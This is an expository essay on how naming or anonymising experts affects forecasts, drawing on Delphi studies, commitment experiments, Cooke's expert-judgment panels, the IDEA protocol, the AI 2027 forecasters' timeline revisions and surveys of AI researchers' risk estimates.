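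Patients and professionals who saw both groups' summaries changed about as many ratings, and by about as much, as those who saw only their own group's, but their changes brought the two groups closer together. Those who saw both summaries agreed on whether to keep an item 74% to 94% of the time, depending on the study, compared with 65% to 82% for those who saw only one. A researcher who measured only how much people changed their ratings would have missed this effect.

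These trials cannot isolate the effect of the labels "patient" and "professional". Some people saw only their own side's summary and others saw both, so the two groups received different evidence as well as different labels. A cleaner design would show everyone both sets of ratings but tell only half the participants which set came from patients and which from professionals. There were also no correct ratings to compare against, so closer agreement might have come from learning, politeness or both.

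### Losing sight of who is expert

Hiding names can remove useful information. If a panel on pandemic risk includes one virologist, the others might sensibly give her estimate more weight on questions about viruses. Khodyakov (2023) notes that Delphi panellists often want to know something about one another to put the answers in context. *The impact of anonymity on perceptions of source credibility (2007)* reports results from electronic meetings which suggest that anonymity can also reduce a source's credibility and influence.

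Naming panellists improves a group forecast only if people defer to the right person. Suppose five panellists forecast inflation and make independent errors. The specialist has an average squared error of 1, and each of the others has an average squared error of 4. A simple average of the forecasts has an average squared error of 0.68. If the panel knows who the specialist is and gives her half the weight, with the rest shared equally, the error falls to 0.50. If it gives that weight to a senior colleague who is no better than the others, the error rises to 1.20. The panel therefore needs to identify the specialist about three times in four for names to reduce the error on average.

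It is unknown whether real panels do that well, and the answer probably depends on the subject. Status may be a good guide to knowledge in a technical speciality where experts get prompt feedback, but a poor one in long-range forecasting.

The evidence that anonymity protects people from the effects of status is also weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Weisband and colleagues put students of different status into groups that discussed ethical dilemmas by computer. According to McLeod, anonymity did not affect members' participation or influence. But 22% of people in the anonymous groups correctly worked out the others' status, more than the researchers had expected. Students who have just met also have far less to fear from one another than a junior analyst has from her manager, so the experiment may understate how much anonymity helps in an office.

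Delphi organisers have tried to recover some of the lost information by asking panellists to rate their own expertise. Dalkey found that a group's combined ratings were a useful indication of how accurate its answer to a question was. Later studies disagreed about whether asking for the ratings affected the results. O'Brien quotes a warning from Encel, Marstrand and Page that such ratings partly reflect personality, and that giving extra weight to people who claim confidence brings back one of the problems of committees. The research on overconfident advisers supports this warning. Bolger and colleagues mention weighting panellists by measured performance instead, which would let an organiser favour the better forecasters without revealing who they are. Performance weighting requires a record of comparable questions with known answers, which many panels on rare or distant events lack.

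## Whether people who have published a forecast resist changing it

Delphi panellists can change an answer between rounds without their colleagues knowing, but an economist who has published a forecast under her name has to change it publicly. If that makes her reluctant to revise, attribution affects her later forecasts as well as her first. Most of the evidence concerns commitment to any first answer a person has put on record, and it suggests that people can be slower to revise a recorded answer even when it doesn't carry their name.

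### Writing down an answer before hearing the group

In Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment, students conformed much less when they had signed their own answer before learning the group's. The experiment also included weaker forms of commitment.

Some students wrote nothing before learning the others' answers. Others wrote their answer on a toy writing pad and wiped it off after each trial, so nobody else could see it. Others used a sheet of paper that they did not sign and later threw away, and the rest signed their sheets and handed them in. The table shows how many of the group's 24 errors students went along with on average.

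| What the student wrote first | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| An answer on the erasable pad | Not tested | 3.90 |
| An answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| An answer on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who first wrote their answers on an erasable pad conformed a third less, although only they would know if they changed their minds. Writing on paper reduced conformity much more, but signing the paper had no further effect. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated anything in ink as public, even though the experimenter had said it would be thrown away. Students could see their answers just as clearly on the pad when they decided, so paper probably had a larger effect because they knew the answers would last. Each condition had only 11 to 13 students, so the exact sizes of these effects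 are uncertain. Still, a Delphi organiser who stores everyone's first answers and sends them back may make people somewhat more reluctant to change them, even without naming anybody.

Deutsch and Gerard also thought that conforming once made it easier for students to conform again. In half of the trials, the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered, which made students less sure of themselves. Students who started with these harder trials made an average of 5.71 errors over the whole experiment, compared with 4.12 for those who started with the easier ones.

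Committing to an answer helped students keep correct answers in this experiment, which is a reason to collect private answers before a panel talks. But the experiment had no trials in which the student was likely to be wrong and the others were right.

### Ignoring a useful hint

In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) offered 54 people, mostly students in Bonn, up to €10 for estimating the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000, and took off 50 cents for every five percentage points of error. In one group, each person wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter then recorded. The others looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then learned that an earlier group, also paid for accuracy, had given an average estimate of 2,615. People who had written an estimate could change it freely.

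Of the 28 people who had committed themselves, 23 had first estimates further from the truth than the hint of 2,615, so they would have done better to copy it. Yet many barely changed their estimates. About 28% of the committed group finished within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of those who had written nothing. The committed group's final estimates were on average 512 peas further from the truth, which cost them roughly €1.70 each.

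Extra effort probably doesn't explain the result, since people who thought harder about the bowl should have been more accurate, not less. The experimenter's knowledge of their first estimates might explain it, if people did not want to look confused in front of him. But *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann 2018), the journal article that followed, attributes the effect mainly to an internal desire to be consistent, which fits the results from the erasable pad. If that is right, hiding names would remove only part of the resistance to revision, and the rest would last as long as people remembered their first answer.

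Casual statements can have a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers used a questionnaire to ask some students how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity, and the average answer was €4.27. When these students later received the money, they donated €5.38 on average, and almost two thirds gave exactly the amount they had stated. Students who had not been asked the hypothetical question donated €7.63. The experiment suggests that an offhand number in an interview could influence what an expert says later, although it tested donations rather than forecasts.

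### When consistency looks like skill

Forecasters may also keep a published forecast to protect their reputation. Falk and Zimmermann asked people to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, and told them that the number was the same in both. In one version, 32 other participants each chose between two of the estimators for a third task, knowing only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. The chooser earned more if the chosen estimator did well, and the chosen estimator received a €10 prize.

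Three quarters of the choosers picked the more consistent estimator. Estimators whose two answers differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being picked, compared with about 22% for those whose answers differed by more than 31. The estimators anticipated this, and their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a version where nobody was choosing.

The choosers' preference for consistent people was sensible in principle, because people who gave consistent answers were also more accurate when nobody was choosing. Once consistency could win a prize, it was no longer associated with accuracy, presumably because poor estimators also repeated their first answers. Forecasters may likewise change their forecasts less if their audience rewards steadiness, which would make it harder to tell who is accurate.

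Falk and Zimmermann's model gives the condition under which someone will stick to a choice she no longer believes in. Suppose an economist has predicted a boom, and new evidence has reduced her own probability of a boom to 30%. Switching to "slump" would raise her chance of being right from 30% to 70%. But suppose her readers believe that half of all economists are true experts, and that true experts never change their minds. If she switches, they will be certain she isn't one, while if she sticks with "boom" they will still give her a 50% chance. In general, she sticks with her first answer if

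αβ ≥ 1 − 2l,

where α is the share of true experts, β is the value of a perfect reputation relative to being right, and l is the probability she now gives her first answer. Here that means 0.5β ≥ 0.4, so she will stick with "boom" if a perfect reputation is worth at least 0.8 times as much to her as being right.

The model's weak point, when applied to forecasting, is what it assumes readers believe. The number of letters stayed the same, so two different answers could not both be right, but the chance of a recession changes with the news, and an economist can be right to say 40% in January and 15% in March. Falk and Zimmermann acknowledge that consistency looks rigid when everyone knows circumstances have changed, which is why politicians who change their minds work so hard to explain what is different.

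### Stock analysts after bad news

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings and revise them several times a year, so researchers can watch professionals react to the same news. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman studied how analysts reacted when they had departed from the consensus in the wrong direction. They used 130,499 pairs of forecasts that 6,202 analysts made before and after quarterly earnings announcements between 1990 and 2008.

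In one example, most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 per share in the first quarter. Analyst B agrees and expects $4.00 for the year, but analyst A expects $1.10 for the quarter and $4.40 for the year. The company then reports $0.90. Just to correct for the first quarter, A has to take $0.20 off her forecast for the year and B has to take off $0.10. Both should also consider whether the bad news affects the rest of the year. B takes off another $0.06 for this, but A takes off only another $0.01.

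Beshears and Milkman found that an analyst who had agreed with the consensus changed her forecast for the year by about 57 cents for each extra dollar by which earnings differed from her own forecast. An analyst who had been a standard deviation away from the consensus in the wrong direction changed hers by about 38 cents, or a third less. They compared each analyst with her own usual behaviour towards the same company, so the difference does not just reflect stubborn people making unusual forecasts.

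The "third less" overstates the stubbornness, however, because it describes only how revisions grew with the size of the surprise. In the same regression, analysts on the wrong side also revised by a fixed extra amount, equivalent to 3.3 cents on a $100 share. With both effects combined, they revised less than analysts at the consensus only if the surprise exceeded about 17 cents. The median surprise across all analysts was 7 cents and the mean was 19. The evidence of stubbornness therefore comes mainly from large surprises, though analysts on the wrong side of the consensus were more likely to face them.

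Beshears and Milkman's comparison of accuracy is more persuasive. They calculated what analysts on the wrong side would have forecast if they had responded like analysts at the consensus, and found that these hypothetical forecasts were more accurate than the real ones. So the stubborn analysts don't seem to have known something that others missed.

Clients did not seem to reward analysts for sticking to incorrect extreme forecasts. Each year a magazine surveys clients to choose an "All-America" team, and membership is a good guide to analysts' pay. Analysts who stuck to such forecasts did worse in the survey, even after adjustment for their average accuracy. The people choosing in Falk and Zimmermann's study liked consistency, but clients who could follow a company's results apparently did not like consistency in a wrong forecast.

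Everyone in the study published forecasts for clients, so the study cannot show whether anonymous analysts would have revised more. It also does not show what the analysts privately believed. Analyst A might have stopped believing her $4.40 forecast and been slow to say so, or she might have persuaded herself that the first quarter was a fluke.

### Frequent small revisions

Having a forecast on record does not stop good forecasters from revising it. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from four years of a geopolitical tournament that scored forecasters on accuracy. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less accurate ones tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large revisions.

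People who revised in small steps were more accurate because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their results do not show that anyone can become accurate by making small changes. People who frequently revised their forecasts looked at more information and scored higher on open-mindedness, so their revisions may have been a sign of their interest in the questions. The tournament's training in forecasting did improve accuracy, though, and seems to have done so partly by making revisions smaller.

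A forecaster who makes full use of her evidence but revises only in small steps should have to revise many times. She can't predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would already have made it. If her first probability is p, the squares of all her revisions, including the last step to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should therefore add up to p(1 − p) on average. If she starts at 0.40, the average total is 0.24, equivalent to 24 revisions of 10 percentage points or 96 revisions of 5 points.

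The Brier score shows what it costs to revise too little. Take again the economist who published a 40% chance of recession in January but privately believes 15% by March. These are the scores she can expect, given what she now believes:

| What she says in March | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.15, her actual belief | 0.1275 |
| 0.30, a partial revision | 0.1500 |
| 0.40, no revision | 0.1900 |

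By moving to 0.30, she goes only 40% of the way to her new belief but avoids 64% of the penalty for not revising, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance between her forecast and her belief. A forecaster who wants to avoid an embarrassing reversal can therefore get most of the benefit of honesty from a partial revision. The remaining penalty is small for one question, but she incurs it every time she is slow to respond.

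### "It almost happened"

Experts may defend a failed forecast even when they don't have to revise anything in public. In his research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts how likely certain events were if their own view of a country was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the experts' confidence in their own view should fall if events favored the rival view.

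For example, suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives a government a 90% chance of surviving, while the rival theory gives it 30%. If the government falls, her confidence in her theory should drop to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%.

If she revised by only 19% of the required amount, as Tetlock's "hedgehogs" did on average, she would still be 72% sure. If she revised by 59% of that amount, as a typical "fox" did, she would be 54% sure.

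Tetlock recorded the arguments experts used to avoid revising their views. Some said the predicted event had almost happened. An expert who expected Canada to break up, for example, could point out that Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. Others said the event would still happen, but later than they had predicted. Others blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen, or said the conditions for their prediction had never been met.

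Any of these defences can be correct. The vote was so close that separation nearly happened, and an expert who had given it a 45% chance would not have been far wrong. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose predictions had failed found the defences much more convincing than those whose predictions had come true, even though a successful prediction can also be lucky.

These experts defended themselves even though the study had promised them public anonymity. This kind of defensiveness therefore does not require a public audience, although some of the experts had probably expressed the same views elsewhere under their own names.

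### Changing the dates after *AI 2027*

In one recent case, forecasters publicly changed their estimates several times. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might come to surpass human abilities, with the decisive events in 2027. Its five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, published it under their own names. The scenario attracted a lot of attention, and the year was in its title.

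Even in April 2025, however, the AI 2027 forecasters' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later than 2027. They later added a note explaining this and saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year. A median can be later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks the event might take much longer than expected but can't come much sooner. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

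The table shows how their published estimates changed. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI is a "superhuman AI researcher" if a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Date | Estimate | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
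| January 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model, and progress slower than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid 2028 (Kokotajlo), mid 2030 (Lifland) | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new forecasting methods that gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) | Evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research |

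AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives reasons for the April revision. The evaluator METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but new results persuaded him that it was doubling every four. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to manage from three years to about one, because a new model had impressed him.

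The November change was larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had thought this less likely. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development.

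Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the group's earlier claims in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. This makes "it will happen later" easier to test than it was for Tetlock's experts. A forecaster can claim indefinitely that she was merely early unless she gives a new date with a probability, which can be checked.

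### How people reacted to the revisions

Some of the press treated the January estimates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the new date for autonomous coding, the early 2030s, with 2027, though Kokotajlo said that he and his coauthors already had longer timelines than that when they published *AI 2027*. They responded with a post correcting such reports and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, explained that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Readers who remember only the title *AI 2027* will see any later median as a reversal, which makes revising more embarrassing than it should be.

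FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the scenario's models before publication, paid more attention to the direction of the changes. It noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland drifted towards its own more conservative estimates during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026.

These revisions are good evidence that people are sometimes willing to change a forecast they have published. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later and then earlier, and each time they gave reasons that others could check. People who respond to news would be expected to revise in both directions, whereas a long series of revisions in the same direction would suggest that they had been responding too slowly. Their plan to publish updates every quarter may have helped, because a revision attracts less suspicion when everyone expects one.

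This case cannot rule out that the forecasters' commitment to 2027 influenced them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presented three methods that gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. The return to the original year in November could reflect attachment to it, strong new evidence, or both. The acceleration METR reported is a substantial reason for any forecaster to expect earlier dates.

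The estimates are also not fully comparable. The milestone changed between August and November, and in August the group decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, the forecasters could say that this condition was never met. That would be fair, since they stated it in advance, but nobody could score the forecast.

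Nobody knows what the same people would have said anonymously, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. These forecasters may also be unusual, because people who hate admitting mistakes are unlikely to promise quarterly updates. To measure how attribution affects revision, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to forecast anonymously or under their own names, give them the same news and ask them again. An AI panel that answers the same questions repeatedly would be well suited to this experiment.

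## Risk panels that name their experts but not who gave which number

*AI 2027* gives its forecasters' names with their dates. Panels that assess technical risks often compromise between that and anonymity. Their reports name the experts and print each one's numbers, but identify who gave them only as "Expert 1", "Expert 2" and so on. The Survey of Professional Forecasters also names its contributors and identifies their forecasts by code number, but the risk panels usually ask experts to write down their reasoning too, and they let some outsiders see who gave which answer.

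### Cooke's disclosure rule

The rule comes from the work of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. In his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), he argued that a scientific method for using expert judgment must let reviewers check all the data, including the experts' names and answers. During the 1990s, the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied his method in a joint study of nuclear accidents. Eight panels estimated, among other things, how radioactive material would spread through the air and how many cancers it would cause.

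*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) drew on that study to set out who should see what. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels, including the nuclear ones, and reported that every study had published its experts' names without linking them to answers.

| Who | Can they see who gave which answer? |
|---|---|
| Readers of the report | No |
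| Other panellists | Only their own |
| Competent peer reviewers | Yes |
| The client who paid for the study | Yes, on request |
| The analysts | Yes |

Clients do ask which expert gave which answer. If a client wants to know who gave the "crazy" answers, Cooke and Goossens suggest that the analyst should offer to say, because the client owns the data, but should add that "knowing will not make things easier for you". Experts are therefore better protected from the public than from the client. A scientist whose laboratory depends on a nuclear regulator might reasonably wonder whether the regulator will ask who gave which number.

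The guide presents the rule as a balance between scientific scrutiny and the protection of experts. If expert judgments are scientific data, other scientists must be able to check them. But experts have employers, and attaching their names to their numbers could create a conflict of interest or expose them to harassment or a lawsuit. Cooke and Goossens imagine a toxicologist at a drug company who learns that his name will appear beside his answers and replies, "if you want the company viewpoint, ask the president of the company". They don't think looking for impartial experts would solve the problem, because all experts have jobs, mortgages and reputations.

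Readers can check a panel's calculations without knowing who gave which estimate, but they can't check whether the estimates follow the interests of the experts' employers. Suppose three industry scientists and three academics estimate how toxic a chemical is, and three of the six estimates are low. Readers may suspect that the low ones came from industry, but only someone who can match the estimates to the experts can find out.

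The rule also denies experts public credit. Lukyanov and Salakhov studied panels that could hide conflicts of interest but always signed their reports. In the panels described here, readers know the experts' employers but not who gave which answer. A toxicologist who gives a number her company dislikes avoids blame, but nobody outside the study learns that she was candid. Experts are also renumbered for each panel, so readers can't track one person's accuracy across studies.

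### Questions with known answers

Cooke's method holds experts accountable for their accuracy, but not publicly by name. The panel's main questions usually can't be checked, since doing so could require causing a nuclear accident. Analysts therefore add seed questions, typically 10 to 30, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Unpublished measurements are a good source of these questions. One nuclear panel answered seed questions about survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and had to wait for data due in 2001.

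Experts give a low, a middle and a high figure for each question. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have, on average, one true value below her low figure, nine between the low and middle ones, nine between the middle and high ones, and one above the high one.

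The calibration score is the probability that, if the expert's probabilities were right, chance would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. If two true values fall below her ranges and two above, with the rest evenly split, she scores about 0.62. If five fall below and five above, she scores about 0.0001. An information score rewards narrow ranges. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight in the panel's combined answer, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

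The nuclear panel on how material disperses in the air had eight experts and 23 seed questions. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.0001 to 0.13, and only three experts received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.90, against 0.15 for a simple average, but this comparison favors the weighted combination because the analysts chose the weights using the same questions. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, still conclude from the wider literature that weighting experts by performance usually gives better calibrated and more informative results than weighting them equally.

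Low calibration scores may be another reason not to publish which expert gave which number. Across the seven nuclear panels that analysts could score, only 6 of the 47 experts' calibration scores listed in the guide reached 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More seed questions make the test harder, so a low score does not prove incompetence, but few scientists would want to explain one to a journalist. In 15 of the 45 panels in the later review, a single expert received all the weight and would have had to defend the whole panel's result alone if names had been attached.

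Cooke and Goossens report that experts overwhelmingly support being scored. Their support may be partly because only the expert and a few others can connect a score to the expert's name.

### Why the weights have to reward honesty

A badly chosen score would reward experts for exaggerating, as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome does. If an expert's weight were the probability she had given to the true cause of a pipe failure, she would do best to claim certainty about the cause she thought most likely. The most reckless experts could then have the most influence on the panel's answer.

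Cooke's weights are strictly proper in a limited sense. Over many questions, an expert can expect the most weight if the percentages attached to her figures match her real beliefs on average. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights also meet the stronger requirement of rewarding honesty on each question.

The calibration score measures the pattern of an expert's answers as a set, so she can improve it with individual answers that she does not believe. For example, she could make 18 of her 20 ranges so wide that they cannot miss, and deliberately place one of the others too high and one too low. Two true values would then fall outside her ranges, as perfect calibration requires. If her middle figures were honest, she would score at least 0.83 about three times in four, whereas an honest and perfectly calibrated expert averages about 0.5. The wide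 ranges would lower her information score, so the trick might not benefit her overall.

A bigger weakness is that nobody scores the estimates of accident risks, which matter most. An expert who wants a reassuring report could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then understate those risks. According to the guide, analysts need not tell experts which questions are seeds, but experts may guess, because seed questions are usually about things somebody has measured.

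The scoring also gives experts little chance to improve, though their answers to the seed questions can help analysts find the better judges. Cooke's experts practise on a few training questions but otherwise don't learn their scores until they have finished. In the forecasting tournament, people accountable for accuracy received scores throughout the season and could learn from them.

### Code names in the IDEA protocol

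Cooke's rule mainly protects experts from readers, while the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") mainly protects them from peer pressure. Panellists first answer privately, then see the group's answers without names and discuss them. They answer again in private, and the organiser combines the final answers mathematically. Peer pressure is less of a concern in Cooke's method because experts do not see or discuss one another's answers before giving their own.

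Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including wind speed and the number of stranded turtles. Combined group answers almost always beat individual ones, and both improved in the second round, after discussion. The consent process asked every participant to invent a code name, so the study can't show whether the names helped, as opposed to the discussion or the second attempt.

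Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA for rare disease trialists*, recommend hiding names so that seniority and reputation sway other panellists less. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a panel of 33 people scored issues in AI and national security anonymously in both rounds for a similar reason. Discussion probably weakens this protection, because someone who argues at length that the water will be unusually warm, for example, has largely revealed her estimate.

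### AI risk models

Researchers have begun to use IDEA to quantify the risks of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage an attack does. Experts estimate these quantities, and a simulation combines their estimates into a total. An earlier project used IDEA to estimate risk from AI systems' results on a test of hacking skills.

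The IDEA protocol specifies what panellists see of one another's answers, but not whether the final report names them or links them to their numbers. Researchers therefore have to decide this for each study and tell panellists before they answer.

Dividing a risk into parts may itself make it easier for panellists to be candid, because none of them has to attach a name, or even a code name, to an alarming total. But it can also hide a shared bias. If the total is the product of five quantities and panellists understate each one by 10%, every answer still looks reasonable, but the total falls by 41%.

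Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, because few people are expert in both AI and a particular kind of attack. They plan to validate the models' answers against those of human experts. This is a sensible check on the models' competence, but if concern about reputation has distorted the experts' answers, a model that matches them will reproduce the distortion.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that there is no consensus on the best methods. They list how to elicit expert estimates as an open question and recommend "transparent and tiered disclosure". Cooke's rule, which has separate arrangements for readers and reviewers, is one model for disclosing experts' estimates.

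### Working out who said what

Even when a report doesn't link answers to names, people may still be able to work out who gave which answer. The nuclear panels had between four and eight experts each, according to the guide's tables. In a panel of four, a reader guessing at random has a one-in-four chance of identifying who gave a particular answer. A panellist who knows her own answers and recognises one colleague's only has to work out which of the other two experts gave each remaining answer.

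Publishing experts' reasoning makes them easier to recognise. The guide encourages experts to consult sources, build models and run computer codes, and to write up what they did. It also tells organisers to choose people with different backgrounds and employers, which improves the panel's accuracy but means that only one member may be known for using a particular model or dataset. The nuclear study's experts were usually better placed than outside readers to recognise each other's reasoning, because they had met at a joint training session that typically lasted two days. Experts on AI risk panels may be especially easy to identify if, as Murray and colleagues say, there are few to choose from.

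Separating names from answers also does not hide who said what when everyone gives the same answer. In the nuclear panel on soil and plants, all four experts had a calibration score of 0.0001, and so did all seven listed for the panel on early health effects. Anyone with the list of members knows each member's score. Likewise, if every member of an AI panel put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%, the public would know that about each named member.

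Organisers could reduce these risks by summarising the reasoning or leaving out identifying details, but readers would then have less to check. Organisers could also recruit larger panels, though that costs more.

### Experience instead of experiments

Cooke and Goossens describe their rule as a procedure "developed over a number of years" and cite no experiment in support of it. Hanea and colleagues say that researchers have tested some of the advice in protocols like these, but that other advice rests on practicality or has no support. Their list of research gaps includes panel size, training and discussion, but not whether to publish names.

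The 45 panels involved 521 experts, so the rule is workable, and many scientists will take part when their names appear. Their participation does not show that unlinking names from answers made the experts more candid. O'Brien's count of studies comparing signed and unsigned questionnaires offers only weak guidance here, because ordinary questionnaires rarely put a respondent's job at risk.

Cooke's panels would be a good place to test the rule. Organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of the experts that the report would link their names to their answers, and tell the other half that it would not. They could then use the seed questions to check whether attribution changed accuracy, and the unscored questions to check whether it moved estimates towards or away from what employers and clients wanted to hear. The trial would have to cover many panels, because detecting a difference of half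 a standard deviation with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 128 people, or 16 panels of eight.

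## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers compared with estimates given in public

Some AI researchers have publicly stated a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and many more have answered similar questions in surveys that didn't name them in the results. Comparing the two sets of estimates shows very little about whether attribution changes what people say, because anonymous surveys also differ a lot from one another for reasons unrelated to anonymity.

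### Why publicity might lower the numbers or raise them

One hypothesis is that researchers give lower probabilities in public. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, suggested several reasons in 2021. Someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. People with high estimates may also worry about starting a panic or being accused of it, and they can expect more demands to explain themselves.

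One researcher in the same discussion reported unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities for transformative AI arriving within ten years, in two conversations with people who seemed likely to dislike high ones. Even in a survey that was probably anonymous, the researcher felt uneasy about giving 65% to claims that reputable colleagues might put at 10%, but gave their real estimate anyway. This is one person's account, so we can't tell from it how common or how strong the pressure is.

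The opposite hypothesis is that publicity rewards alarming numbers, much as television seems to reward confident pundits. A high estimate makes a better headline, and someone whose organisation works to prevent an AI catastrophe might find it awkward to explain a very low estimate to donors.

Both hypotheses could be true, because researchers answer to different audiences. Suppose two researchers each believe the probability is 20%, but in public each reports a weighted average that counts her own belief twice as much as her colleagues' consensus. If one researcher's colleagues say 5% and the other's say 60%, the two will report 15% and 33%. Publicity lowers one answer by 5 points and raises the other by 13, but their average rises only from 20% to 24%.

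### A survey with unusually high answers

In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They included staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research groups in Oxford and Berkeley. Bensinger asked how likely each of two problems was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. One was too little technical safety research, and the other was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

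Forty-four people replied. For the question about safety research, the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. For the one about AI systems' behaviour, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. A reader who had collected earlier estimates, many of them public and signed, ranked these results about fourth highest out of roughly 15.

We would expect this if people are more candid when anonymous. But the same reader pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. They covered attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, machine learning researchers, and, in 2020, people working on AI risk. Anonymity therefore cannot explain why Bensinger's results were so high. Attribution may still hold public estimates down while surveys vary for other reasons, though the reader admitted that this looked like an explanation invented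 to save the theory.

The 2020 survey makes the best comparison, because it went to several of the same organisations.

| | Bensinger's survey (2021) | Earlier survey (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| Median | 20% (safety research), 30% (AI behaviour) | 10% |
| Mean | 30% (safety research), 40% (AI behaviour) | 23% |
| MIRI staff, among respondents who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
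| How people answered | Wrote any probability | Chose from a list |

### Who the organisers asked

Bensinger's colleagues account for part of the gap. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80% on the question about AI behaviour. Without them, the overall mean falls from 40% to about 35%, still far above the 2020 mean of 23%. Another 17 people, who averaged 45%, did not name an employer, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding them as well leaves 22 people with a mean of 28%, close to the 2020 mean, but their median of 26% is still more than twice the 2020 median.

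The 2020 survey also went to more policy groups and small institutes than Bensinger's did. Its organisers wanted people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics.

In a later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts, all told on the consent form that the project was not collecting any personal information. They rated the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but the handful of safety researchers averaged 1.57. A survey with a larger share of safety researchers will therefore show more concern about these risks, whether or not respondents are anonymous.

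### Who replied

Only 38% of the people Bensinger contacted replied. The 73 who did not reply would have had to average about 13% on the AI behaviour question for the whole group to average 23%, as in the 2020 survey. That is possible, but there is little sign that pessimists were much more willing to answer. MIRI staff made up 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

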